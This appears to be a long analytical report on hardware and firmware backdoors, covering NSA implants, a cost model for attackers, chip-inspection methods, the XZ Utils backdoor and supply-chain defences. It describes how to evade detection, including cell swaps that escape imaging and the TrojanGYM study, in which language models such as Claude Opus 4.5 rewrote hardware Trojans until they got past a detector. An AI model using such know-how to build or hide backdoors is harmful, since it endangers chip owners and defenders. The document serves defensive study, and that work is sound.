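Vendors keep changing their products, and a backdoor may stop working whenever they do. FEEDTROUGH, another tool in the ANT catalogue, restored the NSA's implants each time a Juniper firewall started, but only if it recognised the version of the firewall's operating system. When Juniper released a new version, the agency had to add it to a database. Whether JETPLOW was available also depended on which version the Cisco firewall was running, but operators could upgrade JETPLOW remotely.

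Security products also change, and the GENIE request included an extra $5.5 million for testing implants against products such as antivirus software before using them. A further $25.1 million was for buying more flaws and helping the agency's tools stay on their targets. Techdirt and others describe the whole $25.1 million as spending on flaws, but the budget doesn't list separate amounts for the two purposes.

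An exploit can remain useful after the vendor has released a fix, because many owners are slow to install it. TrendAI describes a flaw in Ivanti's remote-access software that the company fixed on 11 February 2025 and a group of hackers began exploiting in mid-March. Owners who installed the fix promptly would have been protected from it by then, so an attacker who wants to reach such owners has to keep buying or finding new flaws.

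The attacker also has to keep the access that made the backdoor possible. A vendor that plants its own backdoor has to do almost nothing to keep that access, since it already has the signing key and the update servers. A thief with a copy of the key can no longer sign updates if the vendor replaces the key and blocks the old one. An insider has to stay in the job and make sure colleagues don't delete the malicious code when they tidy up a file. Even a backdoor in circuitry has running costs, because the attacker usually needs up-to-date software to trigger it.

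### A simple model and its break-even point

The total cost of either kind of backdoor can be written as

total cost = F + uN + mY + pL

where F is the fixed cost of developing and inserting the backdoor, u is the extra cost of each chip, N is the number of chips, m is the upkeep per year, Y is the number of years, p is the chance of exposure, and L is the loss that exposure would cause. Dividing the total by K, the number of useful targets reached, gives the cost per useful target.

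Suppose an attacker is choosing between a circuit backdoor and a firmware backdoor for a chip that hasn't gone into production. The vendor will sell 100,000 of these chips, and 100 of them will go into machines that interest the attacker. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

| | Circuit | Firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost (F) | $4 million | $1 million |
| Extra cost per chip (u) | $1 | $0 |
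| Upkeep per year (m) | $100,000 | $600,000 |
| Chance of exposure (p) | 5% | 10% |
| Loss if exposed (L) | $20 million | $20 million |
| Useful targets (K) | 100 | 100 |

The circuit costs $5.1 million up front plus $100,000 a year, and the firmware costs $3 million plus $600,000 a year. The circuit costs $2.1 million more at first but $500,000 less each year, so the total costs are equal after 4.2 years. The firmware is cheaper after three years, at $48,000 per useful target against $54,000 for the circuit, but the circuit is cheaper after ten, at $61,000 against $90,000.

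The break-even point moves a long way if one of the assumptions changes:

| Assumption | Break-even if halved | Break-even if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Useful targets the circuit reaches | 18 years | Circuit is cheaper from the start |
| Fixed cost of the circuit | 0.2 years | 12.2 years |
| Yearly upkeep of the firmware | 10.5 years | 1.9 years |
| Firmware's chance of exposure | 6.2 years | 0.2 years |
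| Fixed cost of the firmware | 5.2 years | 2.2 years |
| Extra cost per chip | 4.1 years | 4.4 years |

The number of useful targets has the most effect on which backdoor is cheaper. If the attacker can't get a trigger to half the machines that contain the circuit, the firmware stays cheaper for 18 years, longer than most computers last. If half the owners never install the infected firmware, the circuit is cheaper from the first day. The cost of the extra silicon hardly affects the comparison, though people tend to think of it as the main expense of a hardware backdoor.

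The circuit's fixed cost comes second, and in practice it can vary by far more than a factor of two. If the masks already exist, replacing them might add $30 million, and the break-even point would then be 64 years away. The fixed cost may also recur. An owner who replaces the chip after five years removes the circuit with it, and the attacker has to get another one into the next design. Paying the $4 million again would bring the circuit's ten-year cost to $10.1 million, more than the firmware's $9 million. (Firmware for a new chip would need work too, but the attacker could probably reuse more of it.)

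As a simplification, the model uses the same chance of exposure however long the backdoor is in use. Customers and researchers keep old copies of firmware and can compare them with each new release, so the chance of exposure probably rises faster for firmware than for the circuit. That would favour the circuit in a long operation.

If exposure would cost a vendor $10 billion in sales, reducing the chance of exposure by five percentage points would be worth $500 million. The vendor would therefore choose the backdoor less likely to be exposed, even if it cost many times more to build.

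### What flexibility is worth

The model also assumes that the attacker knows from the start which machines matter and that it will want to use the backdoor, but intelligence agencies seldom know either of these things. The NSA expected to cite fewer than 1 per cent of GENIE's planned implants in its reports.

Firmware can therefore save the attacker money, because it can be added later. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the attacker will ever need access to this chip. The circuit has to go in before anyone knows, so the attacker spends $4.1 million on development and silicon either way. With firmware, the attacker can wait until the need arises and then spend at most $6 million on five years' use, which makes the expected cost at most $1.5 million. Waiting saves at least $2.6 million on average, but only if the attacker will still have a way to deliver the firmware. A vendor can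 rely on having one, but an outsider who has broken into the vendor's build system can't.

Aiming a backdoor at 100 machines instead of sending it to 100,000 lowers the chance of exposure, because it leaves far fewer copies for researchers to find. Being able to withdraw the backdoor also lowers that chance. If aiming and withdrawal together halved the firmware's chance of exposure in the example, they would be worth $1 million and would move the break-even point from 4.2 to 6.2 years. The value of being able to repair the backdoor is harder to estimate. A repair may save the whole investment, whereas a faulty circuit could leave the attacker with no useful targets.

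### What persistence is worth

A hardware backdoor's main advantage is its persistence, but some software backdoors are almost as persistent. HALLUXWATER, the ANT catalogue's backdoor for Huawei firewalls, survived operating system upgrades and automatic upgrades of the start-up code. SCHOOLMONTANA let implants on Juniper routers survive even when the owner replaced the memory card that held the operating system. But the NSA had to develop each tool for a particular range of products, and an owner could still remove the implants by installing clean firmware through a method they didn't control.

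A hardware backdoor can also reach machines that never receive updates, such as a controller in a factory with no internet connection. An attacker who didn't alter such a machine before delivery can add a backdoor later only by getting someone or something inside, which can be expensive. The GENIE budget mentions a one-year, $3.4 million effort to deliver implanted equipment destined for al-Qaeda.

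But a firmware backdoor that shipped with the machine would last as long as a circuit if nobody replaced the firmware. It would also need little upkeep, because nothing around it would change. In the example, if the firmware's upkeep were the same $100,000 a year as the circuit's, the firmware would be $2.1 million cheaper no matter how long the operation lasted. A circuit is the better investment against owners who reinstall or inspect their firmware and keep their chips for a long time. Those owners are also the most likely to block the network traffic that would carry a trigger, so the attacker might need a circuit that works without a trigger.

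## Can a hardware backdoor be found?

A backdoor in circuitry leaves physical evidence, because the extra gates, altered cells or misplaced dopants remain in the chip. The backdoor is still hard to find, because it may involve only a few of the chip's billions of transistors and usually does nothing until its trigger arrives. Most search methods also need a golden reference, a design or chip known to be clean, to compare with the suspect one.

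### Checking the design before manufacture

Before the masks are made, engineers can examine the design as readable code or as a netlist without damaging anything. Ordinary verification mainly checks that the required functions work, so it can miss an extra one. A program that looks for backdoors has to search for suspicious structures. It can't find anything that someone adds later, for example at the foundry.

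In a 2025 contest, the design-tool company Cadence gave entrants netlists, with no clean versions for comparison, and asked them to decide whether each contained one of ten known types of Trojan and which gates belonged to it. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu, 2026) describes a program that does this with hand-written rules, roughly one for each type. One type, for example, forces a reset when two particular values arrive one after the other. It has to store the previous value, so the rule looks for a row of flip-flops that share a set of input wires and lead, through comparison logic, to a single flip-flop that controls a reset.

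The program checked 60 test designs in under a minute. It identified all 40 that contained Trojans and correctly cleared 19 of the 20 clean ones, whereas the contest's five best teams were right about 70 per cent of the clean designs. Nader Tehrani and colleagues also scored each method on how accurately it identified the Trojan's gates, where 1 is perfect. Their rules scored 0.957 and the top teams averaged 0.886. A small language model they trained for comparison scored 0.254, because it flagged far too many gates that weren't part of a Trojan.

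The rules had an advantage in this comparison. They depend on knowing the ten types in advance and on related wires having similar names, but the researchers removed all names from the language model's input. The model also had only 25 million parameters and was trained on 30 designs, so its low score is weak evidence about larger models.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than in the contest, where two thirds of the test designs contained Trojans. If one design in a thousand had a backdoor, a tool that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of clean designs would raise about 50 false alarms for each real case. At 30 per cent, it would raise about 300. Ranking code by how suspicious it looks can reduce the work. *TrojanLoC* (2025) uses a language model to score each line of a design's code. Trojan lines ranked in the top few per cent, which cut manual checking by more than a factor of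 ten.

Attackers can also use language models. In *TrojanGYM*, Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four models write Trojans into four designs and ran a detector on the results. The detector used graph neural networks, which learn to recognise patterns in how the parts of a circuit connect. When it flagged a Trojan, the language model received the result and tried again, with up to four attempts in all. The share of Trojans that escaped detection rose from 12.5 per cent on the first attempt to 36 per cent on the last.

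Sreekumar and colleagues infer a detection rate of 64 per cent, but this overstates the detector's performance. In about 40 per cent of cases the language model never produced a working design, so there was no usable Trojan to catch. About three in five of the Trojans that worked went undetected. The most successful model, Claude Opus 4.5, got 11 of its 16 attempts past the detector, and four of the other five didn't work.

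The detector had also been strengthened. It combined four networks and raised an alarm if any of them did, which tends to increase false alarms too. On 14 Trojans from an earlier study, it caught seven, while the original version had caught none. The attackers benefited from access to the detector, which is realistic for a published tool but less so for one that a company keeps to itself. All four language models were behind the best available by the end of 2026, so an attacker could probably do better now, as could a defender who used newer models to read the code.

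### Testing the finished chip

Testers can feed inputs to a finished chip and compare its outputs with those expected from the design. This functional testing leaves the chip intact and doesn't require a clean chip for comparison. It reveals a backdoor only if a test sets off the trigger and the payload then changes an output that the testers check.

Suppose the trigger is one particular pattern of n bits and the testers choose their inputs at random. Each input has a chance of 1/2ⁿ of matching the pattern, so the chance that at least one of N inputs matches is

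1 − (1 − 1/2ⁿ)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−N/2ⁿ)

At a billion inputs a second, testers could try 86.4 trillion in a day:

| Length of the trigger | Chance of hitting it within a day |
|---|---|
| 32 bits | Practically certain |
| 40 bits | Practically certain |
| 48 bits | 26% |
| 56 bits | 0.12% |
| 64 bits | About 1 in 210,000 |

Once the chance of hitting the trigger is small, each extra bit in the trigger halves it and requires only a little more logic. Testers could divide the work among many chips, since every copy of the circuit has the same trigger. But a thousand chips, each tested for a day with different inputs, would have only about a 0.5 per cent chance of hitting a 64-bit pattern. A trigger that needs three 32-bit patterns in a row is roughly as hard to hit as a 96-bit one.

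Testers can do better than chance by working out which wires in the design rarely change and choosing inputs that change them. This helps if the attacker has attached the trigger to those wires, but if someone altered the design at the foundry, the testers' copy doesn't show where the trigger is. *TPAD* notes that testing may also miss "time bombs", which wait for a set time, and Trojans that make transistors age faster. Dorschel and colleagues still recommend routine testing because it is cheaper than physical inspection, but not as a substitute for it.

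### Measuring side channels

Every gate draws some power and adds some delay, so an added circuit may affect a chip's side channels even if its trigger never fires. Testers measure the suspect chip's power use, timing, heat or radio emissions without damaging it, and usually compare the results with those from a golden chip.

The main difficulty is that chips vary even when they come from the same masks. According to *T-TER*, testers can detect a Trojan this way only if its effect is larger than the normal variation between chips. The Illinois processor's memory mechanism, for example, increased the number of gates by 0.05 per cent. If power use varied by 5 per cent from chip to chip, the mechanism's power use would be a hundredth of that variation, and probably less, because a dormant circuit switches little. If testers lower the threshold for suspicion, they flag more clean chips.

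Some methods avoid needing a golden chip by sorting a batch into groups with similar measurements, in the hope of separating altered chips from clean ones. Krachenfels and colleagues point out that this works only if the batch contains at least one clean chip. If a foundry employee altered the layout before the masks were made, every chip would have the same change, so there would be no second group.

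### Comparing the chip with its layout

An electron microscope can show a circuit whether or not it is active. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, presented in 2023, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested whether such images could reveal small changes in whole chips. They used four chips that Thorben Moos had designed during doctoral research, made on 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. The team couldn't add Trojans to finished chips, so Moos altered the layout files instead, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. The chips then differed from their layouts just as they would if a foundry had altered the chips. The team members who searched for the differences didn't know what Moos had changed or where.

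Each chip differed from its layout in ten places. Four had a working cell where the layout showed filler, and six had a different working cell from the one in the layout. In total, there were 40 changes among 3,410,580 cells.

The cells lie beneath the chip's wiring, so the team milled and etched away the silicon from the back, which destroyed the chip. They then photographed the exposed cells with a scanning electron microscope. Software joined the images, corrected their distortion, lined them up with the layout and cut out a picture of each cell. Vias, the tiny vertical connections between a chip's layers, appeared as bright spots. If the layout showed filler but the picture contained vias, the software flagged an added cell. To find replaced cells, it compared each cell with a reference picture of the type named in the layout.

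| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells examined | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Hours of computing | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes and missed three replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. They also got 517 false alarms, or one for every 6,600 cells, few enough for a person to check by eye. Dirt caused some of them. Puschner told Ruhr University Bochum that a speck of dust or a hair could hide a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip. The researchers expected better results from a clean room and a microscope designed for photographing chips.

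The method would take much longer on a large processor. The four imaged areas covered about 6 square millimetres in total. At the 28-nanometre chip's rate of about 37 hours per square millimetre, one microscope would need more than three years to image a chip of 800 square millimetres, roughly the size of the largest GPUs. The finer features of a recent GPU would also require sharper images. Several microscopes could share the work, or inspectors could image only the parts that matter most for security.

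### Cells that look the same

It was unclear whether the three cells were missed because the images were too poor or because the cells really did look alike. In March 2026, Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images to test this. For each type of cell, they lined up 50 examples and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed dirt and noise that affected single images. They then compared types with the same width but different functions. They scored each pair from 0 to 1 by the share of vias that coincided, so a pair with 12 matching vias out of 16 scored 0.75.

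Most pairs were easy to tell apart. The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older processes and 0.5 for the 28-nanometre one. But five pairs in the 28-nanometre library scored 1, as did one pair at 90 nanometres and one at 40. The closest pair at 65 nanometres scored 0.97. The cells in these pairs were logical opposites. A buffer, for instance, passes on its input unchanged, while an inverter reverses it. An XOR gate outputs 1 if its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate outputs 1 if they match.

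Dorschel and colleagues also used their averaged patterns to look for Moos's changes again. They flagged a cell if some other type matched its picture better than the type in the layout did. This method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that Puschner and colleagues had missed. It raised fewer false alarms about replaced cells on two of the chips and more on the other two:

| False alarms about replaced cells | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
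|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method of 2023 | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Method of 2026 | 30 | More than 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

On the 65-nanometre chip, the software mistook bright blemishes for vias. Dorschel and colleagues therefore recommend using the two methods together. The new analysis added little work to an inspection. It ran on a laptop, took about a day for the 28-nanometre chip and less for the others, and needed two to four hours of a person's time per chip.

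The improved method could find every change in the experiment and still miss some backdoors, because Moos made the changes at random. By Dorschel and colleagues' counts, only about 9,600 of the 28-nanometre chip's nearly 1.5 million cells belonged to a type with an exact double. Six random changes were unlikely to affect any of those cells, let alone replace one with its double. An attacker who knows the library can make such a swap on purpose, and averaging many pictures to remove noise can't reveal it, because the two cells look the same in the pictures.

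To show the danger, Dorschel and colleagues designed a backdoor for Ibex, an open-source processor. They replaced three cells with their opposites in a 65-nanometre layout and two in a 28-nanometre one, which made the circuit that checks privileges approve every request. The wiring didn't change, because the replacement cells connect to it in the same places. The researchers didn't need to manufacture either version to judge what an inspector would see, because the 2023 images already showed nearly all the cells involved.

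The case is stronger for the 28-nanometre version, which uses exact doubles. At 65 nanometres, the improved method missed about half of the swaps in the hardest XOR–XNOR pair. If an inspector had an independent 50% chance of missing each of the three swaps, they would miss all three only one time in eight. But they might not recognise a correct alarm among more than 5,000 false ones. Neither version has a trigger, so testing whether the processor refused a forbidden request would expose the backdoor. Dorschel and colleagues acknowledge that adding a trigger would take significantly more swaps.

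Designers can avoid the problem by telling their layout software not to use any cell that has a look-alike. A foundry employee could still put one of those cells into the chip, but it would look different from the cell it replaced. When Dorschel and colleagues excluded all nine affected types from their 28-nanometre Ibex, the overhead was only 0.013 per cent in area, 0.047 per cent in timing and 0.022 per cent in power. Someone would have to check each cell library once, unless its makers gave every type of cell its own pattern of vias. The precaution works against swaps within a library, but not against other changes, such as altered dopants. The researchers expect more advanced processes to have more look-alike cells, though they had only one library of each size.

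### How many chips to destroy

Because this kind of imaging destroys the chip, inspectors can examine only a sample and use the rest. If a fraction f of a large batch contains a backdoor, each chip picked at random is clean with probability 1 − f. The chance that a sample of k chips includes at least one altered chip is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^k

| Share of chips altered | Chance of catching one in a sample of 10 | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
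|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 10% | 65% | 29 |
| 1% | 10% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2,995 |

If an attacker alters the layout before the masks are made, every chip has the change, so examining one is enough. To alter only some of the chips, the attacker would need a second mask set. Sampling works badly against a spy who swaps a few chips in transit, because examining 299 chips at 40 hours each, the time the 28-nanometre chip took, would need about 12,000 hours of imaging and computing.

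The formula also assumes that inspectors always recognise an altered chip. If they recognise it with probability d, the chance of detection falls to 1 − (1 − fd)^k. For a backdoor made only of exact doubles, d is practically zero, so a larger sample wouldn't help.

### Dopants and dormant logic

Ordinary images wouldn't reveal the dopant-level Trojan, but other techniques can make differences in doping visible under a microscope. Dorschel and colleagues cite one from 2014, but expect that getting uniformly good images of a whole chip would be expensive and difficult. An inspector who suspected a particular circuit, such as the random number generator, could examine only that circuit.

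Krachenfels and colleagues tried a method that doesn't destroy the chip. They stopped the chip's clock, made its supply voltage rise and fall about 80,000 times a second, and scanned a beam of infrared light across the back, since silicon is transparent at that wavelength. The changing voltage altered each transistor's reflection by an amount that depended on whether the transistor was on or off. The picture shows the state of the logic while nothing is running, so the inspector doesn't need to know the trigger. The inspector can then compare it with a picture of a clean chip in the same state to find the differences.

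The researchers tested the method on three field-programmable gate arrays, two made on 28-nanometre processes and one on a 20-nanometre process. It revealed very small changes in how the logic was configured, as well as two standard test Trojans, one of which added only six gates. The chips survived, but they had to remove capacitors from the circuit boards, replace the voltage supply on two of them, and prise the lid off one chip after cooling it in a household freezer.

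These chips suited the method well because the researchers could load a clean configuration and then an altered one into the same chip, so manufacturing differences couldn't affect the comparison. An ordinary chip has a fixed circuit, so the inspector would have to compare it with a different chip or the layout. Krachenfels and colleagues argue that the method should also reveal A2's capacitors and altered dopants, because both affect the reflected light, but they didn't test either. They concede that a change to the wiring alone might not show up. The beam they used was about a micrometre wide, far wider than a transistor, though a special lens can narrow it to a quarter of that.

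### Wiring that reveals tampering

A designer can also make tampering easier to detect. A2's two added cells are easy to fit into a layout, but they must connect to a wire that matters for security, such as the one carrying the privilege bit. *T-TER* proposes surrounding those wires with guard wires on every side, so that an attacker would have to cut or move a guard wire to reach a protected one.

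After manufacture, a tester sends a fast electrical pulse along each guard wire and times its reflections, which depend on the wire's length and bends. In the 45-nanometre process used for the study, the smallest useful detour on the lowest layers would lengthen a guard wire by 0.28 micrometres. Manufacturing errors could make a wire at most 0.07 micrometres too long or too short, so two unaltered copies of the same wire could differ by at most 0.14 micrometres. A tester with precise enough instruments should therefore be able to detect the detour. The test leaves the chip intact and doesn't require a golden chip, because the tester can compare the result with the wire's intended length.

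The researchers applied guard wires to a layout that contained a processor, an encryption circuit and a signal-processing circuit. They protected the wires for the privilege bit, the encryption key and a signal that marks the end of a calculation. The guard wires covered every exposed surface of the chosen wires and changed power use and speed by less than 1 per cent. When the researchers instead filled 95 per cent of the layout's cell sites, the layout still had room for A2.

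*T-TER* tests this defence on a layout, not a manufactured chip, and the designer has to know in advance which wires an attacker would want. The defence also covers only Trojans that add components. The Ibex backdoor adds no components and leaves the wires alone, so testing the guard wires would not reveal it. Defending against both attacks would require guard wires and a library without look-alike cells.

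### Monitoring the chip in use

A backdoor that escapes every inspection may still be detected when it acts. *TPAD* adds circuits that continuously check the chip's results. While the main circuit calculates an output, a smaller one predicts some property of that output, such as its parity (whether the number of 1s is odd or even). A third circuit compares the prediction with the actual output and reports an error if they disagree.

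Engineers have long used such checks to catch accidental faults, but an attacker could get around a simple parity check, for example with a payload that flips two bits and so leaves the parity unchanged. *TPAD* therefore checks the parity of randomly chosen groups of bits, and hides the choice from the foundry by putting part of the checking circuit into switches that the chip's owner sets after manufacture. An attacker who doesn't know which groups the circuit checks can't reliably choose a change that will pass.

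The protection more than doubles the area of a general-purpose processor, adding 114 to 165 per cent, and raises its power use by 34 to 61 per cent. It detects between 87.5 and 99.6 per cent of Trojans whose makers didn't study the design in detail. In specialised circuits, such as one that compresses data, the extra area can be as little as 7.4 per cent and the detection rate 99.998 per cent. The researchers report no false alarms, because a correctly working chip always produces results that match the predictions.

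Monitoring misses a Trojan that leaks a key through power use or radio emissions without changing any data. It also detects a payload only after the payload has started to act. An owner could then disconnect a machine that was about to send out secrets, but detection might come too late if the payload was a kill switch. The designer has to build in the monitoring circuits, so the buyer of a finished chip can't add them.

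### When the designer is the attacker

Puschner and colleagues assume that the layout is clean and that any attack happens during manufacture or transport, as do Dorschel and colleagues. This assumption suits a chip company that doubts its foundry, but not a customer who distrusts the chip company itself. If the chip company had designed a circuit to shut the chip down after 500 hours, the circuit would be in the layout, so the images would match the layout and the inspection would show only that the foundry had made what the company ordered.

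| Method | What the inspector compares the chip with | If the designer planted the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Side-channel measurement | A golden chip | The golden chip has the backdoor too |
| Electron-microscope imaging | The layout | The layout includes the backdoor |
| Laser imaging | A clean chip or the layout | The reference includes the backdoor |
| Guard wires | The intended length of each wire | The designer can connect the backdoor without disturbing them |
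| Monitoring in use | Predictions based on the original design | The designer can make the predictions agree with the backdoor |

Functional testing can still find the backdoor if the customer has an independent specification of what the chip should do and the test activates the backdoor's trigger. Comparing chips of the same model wouldn't help, because they would all contain the backdoor circuit.

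The other possibility is to search the design itself for suspicious structures, which requires no golden reference. The vendor would have to hand over the design, which vendors guard closely, and a dishonest vendor could hand over a version without the backdoor. If independent reviewers examined the design and a laboratory then compared images of sample chips with it, the omitted circuit would show up as a difference.

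Without the vendor's help, a customer would have to photograph every layer of the chip and reconstruct the netlist from the images, which would be an enormous job for a large processor. The netlist would show the gates and their connections, but not the designers' labels or comments. An analyst who found a circuit that could cut the power would still have to work out why it was there.

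## Can a software backdoor be found?

An inspector can copy firmware exactly and take the copy apart without damaging the device. Thousands of machines usually run the same file, so the inspector can compare one customer's copy with another's, or one release with the next, and concentrate on the differences. The inspector can also run the code in an emulator, a program that imitates the original machine, and record what the code does.

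### Running the code under observation

*ROSA* describes a tool that searches for backdoors by fuzzing, which means running a program repeatedly on automatically varied inputs. Ordinary fuzzers look for crashes, but a well-written backdoor doesn't cause one. The tool therefore compares similar inputs and reports any that have very different effects. For example, wrong passwords should all produce the same error message. If one opens a command shell instead, the program makes different requests to the operating system, and the tool raises an alarm.

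Fuzzing can find some triggers that random testing of a chip would almost never hit. An eight-byte secret word has 2⁶⁴ possible values. But a fuzzer can split the program's comparison into eight single-byte ones and detect when each one succeeds, so it needs at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 guesses. This fails if the program compares a cryptographic hash of the input, because a nearly correct guess then looks like any other wrong guess.

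The researchers tried the tool on 17 backdoors, seven real and ten made for the test. It found all 17, taking an hour and a half on average, and left about seven suspicious behaviours per search for a person to check. The only competing tool they could get to work, which reads code without running it, was faster but found only four and raised 44 times as many false alarms. All 17 backdoors changed the program's requests to the operating system, which the new tool measures. A backdoor that weakened a random number generator might not change them. Firmware on a GPU's control processor might not make such requests, in which case an inspector would have to watch for something else.

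### What gets in an inspector's way

Vendors usually supply firmware as machine code without the source, and some encrypt it so that only the chip can read it. An inspector can still tell that an encrypted file has changed, but not what the change does. Ma and Wu quote Liu Xinran, a researcher at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, as saying that Nvidia's closed drivers and firmware make it hard to check the H20 for backdoors quickly.

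Some malicious code is never stored as a file on the device. A small program can fetch the rest of a backdoor over the network and run it in memory, where it disappears when the power goes off. To find it, the inspector has to copy the memory while the machine is running, but firmware that controls memory access may be able to hide part of the memory.

An attacker with the vendor's signing key can also send a backdoored update to only one customer. Researchers who download the public version won't find the backdoor, because it isn't there. The victim could discover it by comparing the update with another customer's copy, but would need a reason to check.

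Even when everyone gets the same file, somebody has to examine every release. Comparing each release with the previous one reduces the work, but a new compiler can change most of the machine code even when the source has hardly changed.

Firmware may also need its own hardware to run properly. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes AI agents searching the firmware of small devices for accidental flaws. One agent asked the researchers to buy a Bluetooth sniffer, a device that records radio traffic, because it couldn't confirm a suspected flaw without one.

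### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a free set of tools for compressing files. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu software packages used it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). Lasse Collin had maintained it for years as an unpaid hobby. On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless improvement, and more followed.

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how Jia Tan gained control. Between April and June 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained about slow progress and urged Collin to hand the project to someone else. Collin replied that health problems had limited the work and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Both complainers were probably fake identities, since their email addresses appear almost nowhere else. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the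 code directly, and by March 2023 was building the project's releases.

In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) found that most of the lines Jia Tan contributed were documentation and translations, which took little effort and attracted little scrutiny. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's code competently and answered users' questions. Only eight commits (recorded changes to the code) turned out to be malicious. The first malicious commit came in February 2024, almost 28 months after Jia Tan's first contribution.

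Jia Tan split the backdoor between two places, and hid the scrambled malicious machine code in compressed files that were supposedly for testing. A compression project needs damaged and peculiar test files, so nobody expected to be able to read them. The script that extracted the code was only in the release archives, the packaged copies of the source that distributors download. It was never in the Git repository, the public record of the project's source code. Release archives often contain extra build scripts, so one more didn't look suspicious.

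The script added the backdoor only when someone built a Debian or RPM package, the two main formats for Linux software, on a 64-bit PC. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, suggests this condition was meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. The finished backdoor also checked for some debugging tools and stayed inactive if it found one.

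The target was OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use XZ, but Debian and several other distributors had modified their versions so that they indirectly loaded XZ's library. The backdoor then replaced the function that checks a cryptographic signature during login. Anyone with the attacker's private key could run commands on the server without logging in, and other people's logins appeared to work normally.

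Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the XZ backdoor by accident, and wrote that it "really required a lot of coincidences" (*A backdoor in xz*, andresfreund, 2024). Freund was taking precise speed measurements, which required an otherwise idle computer. OpenSSH was using a surprising amount of processor time, even though the login attempts were failing immediately because of wrong usernames. A profiler, which shows where a program spends its time, traced the activity to XZ's library but couldn't identify the function responsible. Freund then remembered an odd error in an automated test a few weeks earlier.

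The backdoor slowed a failed login from 0.299 seconds to 0.807. Freund warned Debian and other distributors on 28 March 2024 and published the finding the next day. The first release with the backdoor was then just over a month old and had reached several test versions of Linux and openSUSE Tumbleweed, a continuously updated distribution. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reports that the discovery apparently came before anyone could exploit the backdoor.

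The half-second delay came mainly from the backdoor's search through tables in memory for the function it was meant to replace. Jia Tan needed this search because the backdoor was in one project's library and the function was in another project's program. A vendor could write a backdoor directly into the login function of its own firmware, with no search needed. Checking for one secret key might then take a few millionths of a second, a delay Freund would not have noticed.

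XZ is therefore weak evidence that someone will always notice a backdoor in time. Jia Tan's code was public, and distributors had already packaged it, but the discovery depended on an avoidable fault in the backdoor. Fuzzing would probably have missed it, because no fuzzer could guess a valid signature made with the attacker's private key.

Openness did help once Freund was suspicious, because he could trace the delay into the library and compare the release archive with the repository. Another developer, Florian Weimer, isolated the injected code. Debian went back to an older version the day it learned of the problem. A customer who noticed the same delay in a closed GPU driver would probably have just reported a performance problem to the vendor.

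### What reproducible builds, logs and attestation prove

A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it from the same source with the same tools gets exactly the same file. If independent builders all get the vendor's file, the program matches its source. Comparing the files would expose an attack that altered only the vendor's build system, as at SolarWinds, but not a backdoor in the source itself or one added by a malicious compiler that all the builders used.

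For XZ, the result of comparing builds would have depended on which source was used. Two distributors who built the same package from Jia Tan's archive could have got identical files, both containing the backdoor. A build from the Git repository would not have contained it, because the script that extracted the backdoor wasn't there. On the day of Freund's warning, Arch Linux switched to building XZ from Git. One of Jia Tan's earliest contributions had fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds.

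Public logs are a defence against special updates for one customer. The vendor records the hash of every release in a public log that nobody can edit, and customers' machines refuse any file whose hash isn't listed. To send one customer a different file, the vendor would have to list its hash too, and others could ask what the file was for. This works only if customers can be sure that they all see the same log and somebody looks into unexplained entries.

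*Human-Certified Module Repositories* seems too optimistic in arguing that a public record of signatures would have made the XZ backdoor much harder to activate covertly. Collin's statement, *xz backdoor* (Larhzu, 2024), confirms that Jia Tan created and signed the two affected releases. Both were public, so the record would have shown two ordinary entries. Such a record also wouldn't expose a file that everyone receives but that acts on only one machine, as the Equation Group's disk module did by checking serial numbers.

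Remote attestation, such as the H100's signed report, shows which firmware a particular chip has loaded. The customer has to trust the part of the chip that calculates the firmware's hash, since a hidden circuit could report the hash of clean firmware while the chip ran something else. Anyone who extracted the chip's signing key could forge the report. Even a genuine report may not cover code that an intruder adds to memory after the chip has calculated the hash.

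A customer could combine all three defences. Attestation would give the hash of the firmware on the chip, the log would show that other customers received the same file, and a reproducible build would connect it to source code that reviewers could read. Outsiders can't do the last step with closed firmware. According to *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), participants at a 2025 meeting of US government agencies on software security said that users of proprietary software have to trust the vendor, while users of open-source software can judge the code and the process that produced it.

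### AI searches of compiled programs

If reviewers can't read the source code, they have to work from the machine code. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether AI models could find backdoors this way. The researchers planted backdoors in four open-source network programs and gave the models only the compiled versions. The models could use free analysis tools such as Ghidra, which turns machine code into something closer to a programming language. In most tests, a model had to give the address of the malicious function, so correctly guessing that a program had a backdoor wasn't enough.

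The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 49 per cent of the time. Across the models, 28 per cent of checks on clean programs produced a false alarm. The researchers say a skilled person could have found these backdoors relatively easily.

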